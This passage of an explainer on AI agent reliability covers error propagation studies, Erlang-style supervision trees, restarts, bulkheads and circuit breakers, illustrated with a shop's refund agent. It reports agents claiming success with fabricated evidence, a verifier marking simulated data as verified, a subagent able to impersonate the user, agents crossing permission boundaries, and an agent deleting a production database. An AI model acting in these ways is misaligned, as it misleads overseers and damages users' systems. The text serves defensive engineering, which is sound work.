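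The experiment also shows how low error rates can be on simple steps. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 432 numbers for Claude Sonnet 4. If the formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 additions. We can infer little from this about how often an agent would be wrong on a different kind of step, such as deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping.

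### Early errors, late symptoms

Studies of complete runs show how long an error can stay hidden. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The runs combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses, and 1,184 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, then two people reviewed the whole run and decided the final labels. The reviewers agreed closely, perhaps partly because they started from the same draft.

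Three steps were marked in every failed run: the decisive error, which determined the failure; lock-in, after which the run never got back on course; and the first visible sign that something was wrong. Lock-in doesn't prove that recovery had become impossible. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

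In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that it was not in a repository.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 95 failed multi-agent runs behind the earlier table of fault origins. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the fault entered a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67 percent of the run later. In 85 of the 95 runs, the error crossed from one kind of state to another. Typically, one agent put a mistaken belief from its context into a message to a second agent, which then acted on it. Misread observations travelled a median of 8.5 steps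 before the symptom appeared, compared with 5 for fabricated facts.

The 18 percent figure depends partly on the definition, since the annotating model had to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Its choices can be checked against the human labels in Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Three experts marked the decisive mistake in each run and settled uncertain cases together. The model's choice fell within one step of theirs in 52 of the 88 runs. It was earlier than theirs in 37, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption behind the later mistake, and later in 11. The exact position is therefore uncertain, but in both studies the typical error comes well before the midpoint of the run.

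They also agree that agents often have the information they need. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9 percent of decisive errors to information that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted, and 32.8 percent to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7 percent, was an assumption the agent never checked. One agent read the message "sudo: not found", which means a program is missing, but concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory and built everything in a different place.

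### Unused evidence

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), Wang and colleagues found evidence in the record that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs and failed to act on it in 60 (88 percent). In 41 of those 60, they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and went on as before. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

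An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 percent). In another 14 runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify". A response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or a retry. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

In Magentic-One, one of the systems in the sample, a response to an error can leave the error in place. The orchestrator tracks progress in a ledger and often detected that the team was stuck in a loop. It then wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in another form.

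These figures don't measure coverage, because every run in the sample failed. A team that found the contradiction and corrected its belief would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. So the finding that no response removed the wrong state is much less surprising than it sounds.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs and found that 71 percent had recovered from at least one error. Combined with the 1,184 failures, this means that roughly 27 percent of the runs containing an error still succeeded. This is a rate per run, so it is not the *c* in the formula. Many of the failures also came from tasks that the agent lacked the skill to complete.

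Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74 and 72 percent). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs, but in only 37 percent of failed runs before lock-in. Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself, since failed runs usually leave little time between the error and lock-in. Still, the similar signal rates suggest that making errors more visible would not be enough by itself.

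Only 18 percent of the failed runs ended quickly after lock-in. In 24 percent, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39 percent of the steps wasted after lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a cap on recovery effort. A cap of 5 steps would be too strict, because about half of the successful recoveries took longer.

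Agents in 26 percent of the failed runs claimed success with fabricated evidence, and 84 percent of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. This timing gives some support to the idea that agents make things up under the pressure of repeated failure, although the experiments with broken tools did not support it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that failures often began with a fabrication. They counted any invented fact or check, including a made-up file path passed to a tool, while Zhao and colleagues counted false claims that the work had succeeded.

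### One symptom, several origins

Labeling the visible failure doesn't show a developer where the error came from. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that teams of agents often do little better than a single agent. The researchers studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They sorted failures into 14 types, such as repeating a step or verifying a result incorrectly, and grouped the types under system design, cooperation between agents, and checking of results.

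Wang and colleagues labelled their own runs with these types and compared the labels with the origins of the faults. Incorrect verification occurred in 44 runs. The error behind it was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A verifier would have needed a different check for each kind of error, such as looking for the source of a fabricated fact or comparing the team's task with the user's original request after a garbled handover.

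A verifying agent therefore adds less coverage than it would if it failed independently of the other checks. Two checks that each catch 90 percent of errors catch 99 percent together if their misses are independent, but fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. Avižienis and colleagues warn about common-mode failures, in which parts that the designers assumed to be independent fail together. A verifier that receives the same summary as the worker, including its false claim, is likely to miss the same error.

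### Catching an error in time

Wang and colleagues also had the annotating model label each fault with the controls that could have caught it. The most common label was an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored, which applied to 74 percent of runs. A task contract, which fixes the goal and limits before work begins, applied to 67 percent, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them applied to 43 percent. For 20 runs, the most direct remedy was provenance, a rule that the system stores no fact without its source.

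Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place. The annotating model also had access to each full run and to the fact that it had failed. It rated its confidence as high in only 38 records.

A monitor that has to work during the run does much worse. Zhao and colleagues took 2,659 opening segments from 600 runs, half of which failed, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the run had already passed lock-in, without showing it the outcome. Its alarms were right 82 percent of the time, but it caught only 18.2 percent of the locked-in runs when given just the task name, and 28.8 percent when also given the core requirements. It flagged at most 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in.

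The requirements helped most where the agent's behaviour looked normal. They raised the share of errors caught from 3 to 22 percent when the agent had neglected an explicit requirement, but only from 38 to 42 percent for faults in the environment, which tend to show in the agent's own behaviour. This monitor could only read, and one that ran its own queries might do better. Its results are still a reason to treat the 74 percent for an independent judge as optimistic.

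### Answers that no agent produced

The harness can also hide an error from everyone downstream. The content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found were all in Magentic-One runs, and the model provider returned an explicit error code for them. In all but one of these runs, the experiment's script then printed a line marked "FINAL ANSWER", so anyone who read only the output saw no sign of the error. Printing the error would have made the failure visible.

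None of the 126 runs from the other system in Who&When ended this way, so the crashes all come from one setup and are weak evidence of how often harnesses do this in general. They still affect research on assigning blame automatically, because a method tested on these runs can score well by blaming the agent that browsed the web, even though the script produced the answer.

Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that ended abnormally, mostly because of the infrastructure or the harness. This removed 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs. The exclusion gives cleaner data on how agents behave, but it also makes the share of failures attributed to the environment, 9.4 percent, lower than it would be with those runs included. A shop that relies on a refund agent has to deal with the crashed runs as well.

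### Going back to before the error

According to the annotating model, restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have followed it again. In the other four, the error had already spread into state the agent shared with others.

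Even in the 35 runs, something would have to identify the right moment to return to. A checkpoint saves the state but doesn't detect errors, which is presumably why the annotating model listed checkpoints for only one run when naming the controls that would have caught the fault. If an error enters a fifth of the way through a run and shows up near the end, most of the checkpoints already contain it, including the latest.

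The sample also makes restoring look easier than it would be in the refund run. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the only thing to reverse was the agent's own state.

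## Does restarting a failed worker help when the worker is a language model?

Programmers have long restarted programs that crash. The best-known way to organise restarts is the supervision tree, in which supervisor processes restart or stop the workers below them. It comes from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson created in the 1980s for telephone systems, and several developers have adapted it to AI agents. In experiments, a restart works well when the fault was temporary or when a failed attempt has left misleading text in the agent's context. It works poorly when the agent would make the same mistake again. A wrong answer returned without a crash also gives the supervisor no signal to trigger a restart.

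### Let it crash

In *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003), one of Erlang's designers, assumes that every large program contains errors and asks how a system can still behave reasonably. An Erlang system consists of many small processes that share no memory and communicate only through messages, so a crash in one cannot corrupt another's data.

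Workers do the job and contain little code for handling errors. If a worker meets a problem it can't solve, it crashes, and its supervisor receives a message with the reason. The supervisor can run on a different computer, so it survives even if the worker's machine fails. Keeping the error-handling code separate also lets programmers write it once, because it is much the same across applications.

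If restarting the worker doesn't get a task done, the supervisor tries a simpler task, and if that fails, an even simpler one. Simpler tasks need simpler software, which is more likely to work. As the tasks get simpler, the goal shifts from providing full service to protecting the system from damage. In the refund run, if the subagent fails to write the summary for the finance department, ordinary code could produce a plain table of the refunds. If that fails too, the harness could save the raw payment records and alert someone.

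Armstrong also requires a permanent error log that survives a crash, so that people can later find out why the system failed and repair it.

Another of Armstrong's rules is that a program should raise an exception (an error signal that crashes the process unless some code handles it) when its specification doesn't cover a case. For example, if a program translates instructions into numeric codes, and its specification gives codes only for "load" and "store", it should raise an exception when it receives "jump". Armstrong complains that many programmers instead see such gaps as a chance for "creative guess-work". When a program follows the rule, the crash shows where the specification is incomplete.

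Restarting failed workers has a good record in telephony. Ericsson's AXD301 switch contained over a million lines of Erlang, and Armstrong reports that people considered it one of the most reliable products the company had ever made.

### When to restart and when to give up

Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of supervisor. An OR supervisor restarts only the worker that crashed, while an AND supervisor stops and restarts all its workers, because they depend on each other. *Supervisor Behaviour*, part of the documentation for Erlang's standard libraries (OTP), gives these rules different names and adds a third.

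| Rule | What the supervisor restarts | Possible use in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| one_for_one | Only the crashed worker | Subagents handling separate batches of orders |
| one_for_all | All its workers | Subagents that rely on the same shared notes |
| rest_for_one | The crashed worker and all those started after it | A chain of lookup, refund decision and summary |

Each worker also has a restart type. A supervisor always restarts a permanent worker, restarts a transient one only if it ended abnormally, and never restarts a temporary one. In the shop, the subagent that watches for new disputes could be permanent, and the one that writes the summary could be transient. The subagent that sends payments should probably be temporary, because running it again could pay customers twice.

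Erlang limits how often a supervisor can restart its workers, so that it doesn't endlessly restart one that keeps crashing for the same reason. The limit is set by two numbers, the intensity and the period, which default to one restart and five seconds. If a supervisor would need more restarts than that within the period, it stops all its workers and then itself. The supervisor one level up then either restarts it or stops as well.

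These limits multiply when supervisors are nested. Suppose two levels of supervisor each allow three restarts, with periods long enough to count them all, and a worker crashes every time it runs. The worker starts once and restarts three times, and its fourth crash brings down its supervisor. The upper supervisor restarts the lower one three times, so the lower one runs four times and the worker starts 16 times before the upper supervisor shuts down. With three levels the worker starts 64 times, and in general *r* restarts at each of *L* levels allow (*r* + 1)ᴸ starts.

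For an ordinary program, 64 starts may take less than a second and cost nothing. For a subagent, they could be 64 long model runs, each billed separately. Retries inside the software that contacts the model provider add another level. If that software repeats a failed request three times, two levels of supervision lead to 64 requests. Erlang's documentation recommends against using the same limit at every level and suggests a lower one at the top.

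The default period of five seconds is also too short for agents. A subagent that takes two minutes to fail will never need two restarts within five seconds, so a supervisor with the default settings would restart it forever. A harness should use a period of hours or count restarts per task.

### A supervision tree for the refund run

In an agent system, the subagent is the worker and the harness is the supervisor. A run can count as a crash if it ends with an error label, for example because the subagent reached its turn limit, or if its result fails a check. The harness restarts the subagent by discarding the subagent's context and starting a new loop from a checkpoint. When the subagent reaches the restart limit, a person takes over.

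Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes a supervision tree as part of a larger design for organisations made of agents. A restarted worker loads the last accepted checkpoint and receives a narrower task and outside evidence of what went wrong. The system retries only transient errors. If an error such as a missing permission would recur on the same route, the worker stops and passes the problem up the tree. An error that affects several groups of agents halts the whole organisation. Repeated failures eventually reach a person, together with the evidence. The prototype passes a problem up after about three restarts, though Zhu does not claim that this number is right in general. Zhu has tested the prototype only on small samples and makes no broad claim about its performance.

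Suppose the harness divides the 400 disputed orders into batches of 20, and the subagent handling orders 201 to 220 reaches its turn limit at order 217. The harness starts a new subagent with the original refund policy, the list of orders already settled, and a note that the previous attempt ran out of turns. If three restarts fail, it sets the batch aside and sends the log to someone in finance, while the other batches continue.

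Restarting the worker from a checkpoint only works if something checks the orders before the harness records them as settled. Otherwise the checkpoint may already contain the error that caused the failure.

### Why the supervisor should be ordinary code

A developer could instead ask a second model to supervise, or ask the agent to handle its own failure. *Supervision*, from the documentation of Civitas, an open-source system for running agents, recommends that a separate supervisor decide what to do after an error, rather than the part that failed, because an agent's state after an error is not always predictable. A second model that reads the same context is not separate in this sense, because it starts from the same false statements.

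In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well models recover when they continue from a history that contains an error. They collected 129 mistakes from agents' own attempts at tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models then continued from just after each mistake, except that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.4 mini ran on only 75 of them. The models got one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan.

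Without help, the models corrected 2 percent of the errors. They still corrected only about 2 percent when told that there was an error, or even where it was, but corrected 11 percent when given a repair plan. Complete recovery also required finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the error. The plan raised the rate of complete recovery from 2 to 5 percent. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of cases without help and in 27 percent with a plan.

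These rates understate the models' ability, because the researchers had established a fix for only 57 of the errors and had proved 15 unfixable. When given a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely from 54 percent of the errors with a known fix. It was the only model that clearly benefited from the smaller hints. In the customer-service tasks, it corrected 24 percent of errors without help and 37 percent when told where the error was. A strong model might therefore make a better supervisor than the averages suggest. However, the experiment tested agents continuing their work, so it is only indirect evidence about a second model whose sole job is to supervise.

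In a further test, the harness itself corrected the error before the model continued, but the model undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Dokme and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that the conversation still pointed toward the original mistake. If so, a supervisor that repairs a database should also replace the context of the agent using it.

Ordinary code can count restarts, enforce limits and compare totals without being influenced by the agent's account of events, but it can't judge whether a customer's complaint is plausible. Zhu therefore has ordinary code control the workflow and uses models only to review the work. Each model starts with a clean context.

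### What a restart clears

A fresh start helps most when the fault has already passed. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) cites data from the monitoring company Datadog in which about one in twenty model requests failed in February 2026. In their experiment, the researchers interrupted agents with one temporary fault: a rate limit, a malformed model reply, a tool error or a timeout. Some agents then restarted the task from the beginning with their tools reset, while others resumed where they were with an error notice in the context.

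| Model | Correct after restarting | Correct after resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 112 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 31 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The table covers faults early in the task. With Qwen3 30B, the agent succeeded in 93 percent of runs after a restart, the same rate as in runs without a fault. The success rate was lower when the agent resumed instead, even though the fault had also cleared by then. This suggests that the interruption left something in the context that made the agent more likely to fail.

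Restarting had a smaller advantage when faults came late in the task. After late faults on the model's side, both methods succeeded in 56 of 60 runs. After late tool errors, restarting succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and resuming in 24. A late restart also repeats most of the work. After early faults, restarting used 22 percent less energy per correctly finished task than resuming did, but after late faults, resuming used 24 percent less than restarting.

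Panigrahy and colleagues also tried a compromise called rollback, which returns the conversation and the tools to the start of the user's current request. It succeeded in 27 of 30 runs after late tool errors. Across all the faults tested, rollback used on average 6.5 percent more energy than the lowest-energy method for each fault, compared with 15.2 percent for always resuming and 18.7 percent for always restarting. This favours small batches in the refund run, because restarting a small batch repeats little work and still discards the confused context.

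The researchers used only tasks that each model had solved reliably without faults, so their results show that a restart can restore normal performance, but not that a restart can improve it. They also ran a small test with wrong steps that produced no error message. Restarting gave a correct result in 12 of 13 runs and resuming in 3 of 13. This comparison is rough because they excluded runs in which the agent corrected itself, which left different runs in each group.

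Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested restarts on harder work, 82 engineering tasks that each had a hidden list of requirements. After every submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met. One group of agents continued without restarting. Another started from scratch with notes on earlier attempts. A third returned to an earlier checkpoint, with both context and files restored, and received a note about what had failed. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents that continued stopped making progress earliest. Agents that started from scratch completed more tasks, and those that returned to a checkpoint completed the most.

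In this system, the agent decides when to go back and how far, which is some evidence against requiring that only ordinary code supervise. But the agent relies on a test outside the model to detect errors in its work, and few agents in ordinary use have such a test.

### What a restart leaves in place

A restarted agent gets the same task description and uses the same model. If the shop's policy gives a limit of "within 30 days" with no start date, a new subagent may well count from the day of purchase, as the last one did. A restart would help if the misreading was a rare slip, but not if the wording leads the model to the same interpretation nearly every time. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs, and the model they used to annotate the runs estimated that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35.

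In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) argues that retries are less likely to succeed because the failed attempt stays in the context. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and every later one with a lower probability *p*₁, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᵏ⁻¹. If the harness clears the context before every attempt, the chance in the model rises to 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᵏ.

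Yang applies this model to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of a set of real programming problems on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6 percent within three. The model gives 81.2 percent when *p*₁ is 11.3 percent, but this is weak support for the model because Yang chose *p*₁ to match that one figure. A different *p*₁ would have matched any other result between 76.1 and 98.6 percent equally well.

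Yang's other data suggest a different explanation. USEagent, another coding agent, started fresh on each attempt. It solved 33.2 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five. If its attempts had been statistically independent, it would have been expected to solve 86.7 percent within five. OpenHands solved 44.1 percent within five, against an expected 79.0 percent. A polluted context can't explain these gaps. Yang attributes them to some tasks being much harder than others, which could also account for some or all of the gap for Verdent.

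USEagent's figures would fit an agent that solves about half the tasks on two out of three attempts and never solves the rest. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but such an agent would gain little after its third attempt, even with a clean context. The restart limit does more than save money, because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task.

Restarts can't fix repeatable bugs in ordinary software either, so Armstrong adds simpler tasks and an error log that people read. A harness can also change something between attempts, for instance by narrowing the task, switching models, or asking a person to clarify the policy. Restarting without changes until a result passes a check is risky because a wrong answer may eventually pass.

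### Workers that guess

The supervision tree depends on workers crashing when they don't know what to do, but language models often give an answer instead. A model that has seen codes only for "load" and "store" may well answer 3 when asked for the code for "jump", and the harness would record the run as a success. In the experiments with broken tools, agents that received partial data often reported a wrong total as fact. No supervisor would have restarted them, because they had ended normally.

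A partial remedy is one of Armstrong's rules for ordinary programs, which is to turn requirements into checks that run with the program and raise an exception when a requirement is not met. Armstrong's example is a time limit on a function that could loop forever, similar to a turn limit for a subagent. In the refund run, the harness could compare the number of orders processed with a separate count from the database, and confirm that the payment provider has a record of every refund in the summary. If the policy is precise enough to write as code, the harness could also calculate the 30 days itself. The supervisor can then respond to a failed check as it would to a crash.

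Such checks need to cover damage as well as the finished task. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, 84 runs passed the task's own test after an error, but 40 of them had left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

### Supervised agents in use

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports the longest trial of a supervised agent. The system it describes, also called Springdrift, is designed for agents that run for weeks and uses Erlang's original supervisors. A main agent hands work to seven specialist subagents, six permanent and one transient. The system operated on 19 of the trial's 23 days, and the supervisors handled 714 model timeouts and several subagent crashes without human intervention.

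This is good evidence that supervisors can keep an agent running through obvious, temporary faults, but it is little evidence about whether the agent's answers were right. In the system's own log, 77.5 percent of 494 entries were marked as successes, 19.6 percent as partial successes and 2.8 percent as failures, but Brady did not rigorously check the agent's accuracy. The trial also involved only one installation and one user, and did not compare the system with the same system without supervisors.

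When a Springdrift subagent hits tool errors but still returns a result, the main agent receives the result with a note that it may be unreliable. During the trial, the agent found a flaw in how its subagents asked for human help. A subagent's question entered the main agent's input as though the user had typed it, so a subagent could in effect impersonate the user. Subagents now report only through the result they return. A harness that escalates failures to a person needs a similar safeguard, or a faulty worker could appear to answer its own request for help.

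*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for homes and factories in which a model writes small programs that run as agents, for example to turn on a lamp when a camera detects a person. Its supervisor restarts only the agent that crashed, with its saved data. Unlike Erlang's supervisors, it keeps restarting an agent however often it crashes, because most outages end and an agent that had stopped for good would stay down until someone noticed. After repeated crashes, it waits longer before each restart, up to an hour. This is sensible for a lamp, but customers could wait days for refunds while a subagent failed once an hour. The one exception to restarting is an agent whose code doesn't compile, which the system reports to the user and leaves stopped.

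When an agent's code keeps producing errors, Wactorz also asks a model to rewrite it. In a demonstration, a user requested a program that counted people and divided the count by zero once it reached ten. A restart would not have helped, because the saved count would have triggered the same error. The model rewrote the program, which then kept counting to 11 and 12 but no longer did the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that such a repair restores "liveness, not intent". They report only this scenario and have not measured how often repairs succeed.

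Wactorz, Civitas and Terraphim, an open-source Rust library for agents, all offer Erlang's style of supervision outside Erlang. Wactorz's supervisors are written in Python. Such copies can contain errors. *Supervision Without Blocking* (Uwejan and Dogdu, 2026) catalogued 24 classes of defect in the supervisors of four Rust frameworks for general software. Eight of the classes arise because these supervisors handle several events at once to stay responsive, whereas an Erlang supervisor normally finishes dealing with one crash before it reads its next message.

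In one defect, if someone stopped a worker while its crash report was still waiting, the supervisor recorded the crash as a deliberate stop and didn't count it, so a worker that kept crashing could escape the restart limit. In an agent system, the same defect could prevent a failing subagent from ever being escalated to a person. In another case, a late report about a worker's previous run made the supervisor treat the healthy replacement as dead.

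Uwejan and Dogdu repaired all 24 classes of defects in their own framework, which was also the source of most of the findings. They found two of the seven broader groups of defects in the other frameworks, and none of the four frameworks was built for AI agents. They also explain that where tasks must voluntarily give up control, no repair lets a supervisor stop a task that never does. A harness that must be able to stop a stuck subagent should therefore run it as a separate operating-system process.

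## How do bulkheads and circuit breakers limit the damage?

A supervisor acts only after a worker has failed. By then the worker may have spent the run's money, tied up connections that other workers need, or changed data it shouldn't have. Bulkheads and circuit breakers limit this damage. A bulkhead divides resources or permissions in advance so that a fault in one part can't reach the others. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing component while the rest of the system keeps running. Both work well against failures that spread, but they do little about a mistake that every part makes independently, which is a serious gap when every part runs the same language model.

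### Separate pools

Bulkheads are the watertight walls that divide a ship's hull, so that a hole floods one compartment and the ship stays afloat. Michael Nygard applied the idea to software in *Release It!* (2007), a book about keeping large systems running. In cloud software, a bulkhead is usually a separate pool of connections or worker threads for each outside service.

Suppose the shop's harness can run 20 calls at once, and its subagents together make two calls a second to the payment provider. Each call normally takes a fraction of a second. If the provider hangs, each call waits 30 seconds before timing out, so payment calls fill all 20 slots within ten seconds. Database queries then have to wait too, although the database is working. If the harness reserves eight slots for payments and twelve for everything else, payments still stop but the queries continue. The drawback is that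 payment calls can't use the other twelve slots on a busy day, even when they are free.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* recommends treating an agent's memory, tool access and login service as separate failure domains, each with its own timeouts and retry rules. It also recommends a switch that lets operators turn off one unreliable tool without stopping the agent.

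### Four partitions for an agent

Separate pools protect only against one service using up resources the others need. An agent can also overspend, act outside its task, pass on a false claim or delete the only copy of something, and each of these needs a different partition.

The simplest bulkhead is a budget for each subagent, with limits on time, tool calls and tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for). If the refund run has $40 to spend on 20 batches of orders, a limit of $2 per batch keeps a looping subagent from wasting more than $2. The drawback is that some batches will hit the limit just before they finish, while others leave money unspent. Budgets also fail to stop most harmful errors, because an agent can do a lot of damage in a few steps. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of 16 models on tasks with and without added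 hazards. Failures were common, but fewer than 1 percent of runs reached the limit of 70 steps.

Permissions and credentials determine what each agent can read and change, so they can stop a mistaken action from reaching systems outside the task. The same tests suggest that agents often need such limits, since they wrote across a boundary in 24.5 percent of runs when the task's environment contained a boundary hazard, compared with 0.5 percent of runs without hazards. In the refund run, the subagent that writes the summary needs only read access, and the payment credential could be limited to refunds no larger than the original order. But someone has to work out these limits for every subagent, and a limit that is too tight blocks legitimate work. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that met a permission error seldom reached the right answer.

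A context partition restricts what a subagent returns to its parent. Passing on only the final message keeps failed attempts and confusing tool output out of the parent's context, but a false claim in that message still reaches the parent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases where one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input.

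Such claims are also harder to catch when the channel is too narrow. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that injected faults into the messages between agents in 29,000 runs, where 21 percent of the failures gave no immediate signal. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53 percent of tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3 percent, because the flat teams had another path for the evidence. A subagent could therefore return a short message with order numbers and payment references that the harness can look up itself.

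The last partition separates data from its backups. An agent that could delete or corrupt the shop's database should have no credential that can change the backup. The shop has to pay for storage and regularly test that the backup can be restored, and restoring it loses any changes made since the last copy. The shop also needs older copies, because the latest backup, like the latest checkpoint, may already contain the error.

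### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker sits between a caller and a service and has three states, whose names come from electrical switches. While it is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts failures. Once failures reach a threshold, it opens, and further calls fail immediately without reaching the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets one or a few test calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

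Suppose a breaker on the payment provider opens when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed, then waits five minutes before each test call. The subagents have finished, and a single agent is working through the remaining orders one at a time when the provider goes down for an hour. Each call times out after 30 seconds. Without a breaker, the agent would make 120 failing calls in that hour. With one, the tenth failure opens the breaker after five minutes, and about ten test calls fail before the provider recovers, for a total of roughly 20 failing calls. The harness can set the affected orders aside and let the agent do other work in the meantime. The test call should be harmless, such as looking up an old payment, because a refund that times out may still have gone through.

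With a threshold of two failures in a row, the breaker would react within a minute, but it would also open during brief disturbances that a single retry would have overcome.

A breaker also helps an agent by replacing a slow failure with an explicit error. In Kraishan's experiment, agents noticed explicit errors far more often than wrong values. The error message can also include a notice that the provider is down and an instruction not to guess the result.

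The harness may also offer a substitute while the breaker is open. AWS suggests switching to another model or using a cached answer instead of a fresh lookup. A cached answer can introduce an undetected error if it is out of date. For example, an order that was unpaid an hour ago may have been paid since, so the harness needs to tell the model how old the answer is.

### When retries and breakers make an outage worse

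Brooker, in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that retries mostly make things worse in real distributed systems. Overload often causes the failures that trigger retries, and retries add to it. If clients retry every failed request three times, a service that fails every request receives four times its usual load. The load is even higher if several layers of software retry, because nested retries multiply. The extra traffic can prevent the service from recovering.

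Many people replied to Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, that circuit breakers solve this problem. He agrees that they can prevent wasted work and let a system keep running without an optional feature, but objects that large systems usually fail only partially, and a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one.

Brooker's example is a database that stores customers in three parts by the first letter of their names: A to H, I to R, and S to Z. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the first part, while requests for Jane and Tracy still work. With the threshold of one half used above, a breaker on the whole database opens if more than half of the calls are for names from A to H, which also blocks requests for Jane and Tracy. If fewer than half are, the breaker stays closed and does not relieve the overload.

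The shop could have the same problem if its payment provider failed for only one card network. A separate breaker for each network would help only if the provider's systems are divided that way. Brooker points out that callers usually don't know how a service works inside, and mostly shouldn't. A single breaker is therefore safest for faults that affect every call, such as an expired access key. For partial faults, the better bulkhead is often on the provider's side, where the operators know which part is failing.

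### Calls that succeed with the wrong content

An ordinary breaker counts errors and timeouts, so it doesn't open when an agent's calls succeed but their content is wrong, as when the refund agent misreads the 30-day rule. To catch such mistakes, the breaker has to track a different signal, such as the share of results that fail a check. For example, the harness could stop the refunds when three of the last 20 decisions conflict with its own calculation of the dates.

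*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out scores that a breaker could use more generally. A developer first writes a contract, which is a list of rules that code can check at every step. A single violation of a hard rule is a breach, but the agent may violate a soft rule as long as it corrects the violation within a set number of steps. For example, a rule against refunding more than the customer paid would be hard, and a rule that each decision must cite the delivery date could be soft.

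The contract also feeds a drift score, which runs from 0 to 1:

*D* = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules violated) + 0.4 × (change in the pattern of actions)

The weights are defaults. For the second term, the harness compares how often the agent has recently taken each kind of action with how often it occurred in a reference run that followed the rules. It measures the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two have no kinds of action in common.

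The second term of the drift score needs no rule about refund dates, but it can be very insensitive. Suppose the agent normally makes one database lookup and one payment check per order and issues a refund for every second order. If it misreads the policy and issues half as many refunds, the pattern of actions changes by only about 0.01, which adds 0.004 to the drift score, too little for any sensible threshold to catch. Counting refusals directly would show the refusal rate rising from 50 to 75 percent. A breaker for wrong content therefore works best with a signal chosen for the task, but even then a rise in refusals could mean that this month's disputes are weaker.

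### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Published accounts conflict, but PocketOS's founder and the company that hosted the database have both described what happened.

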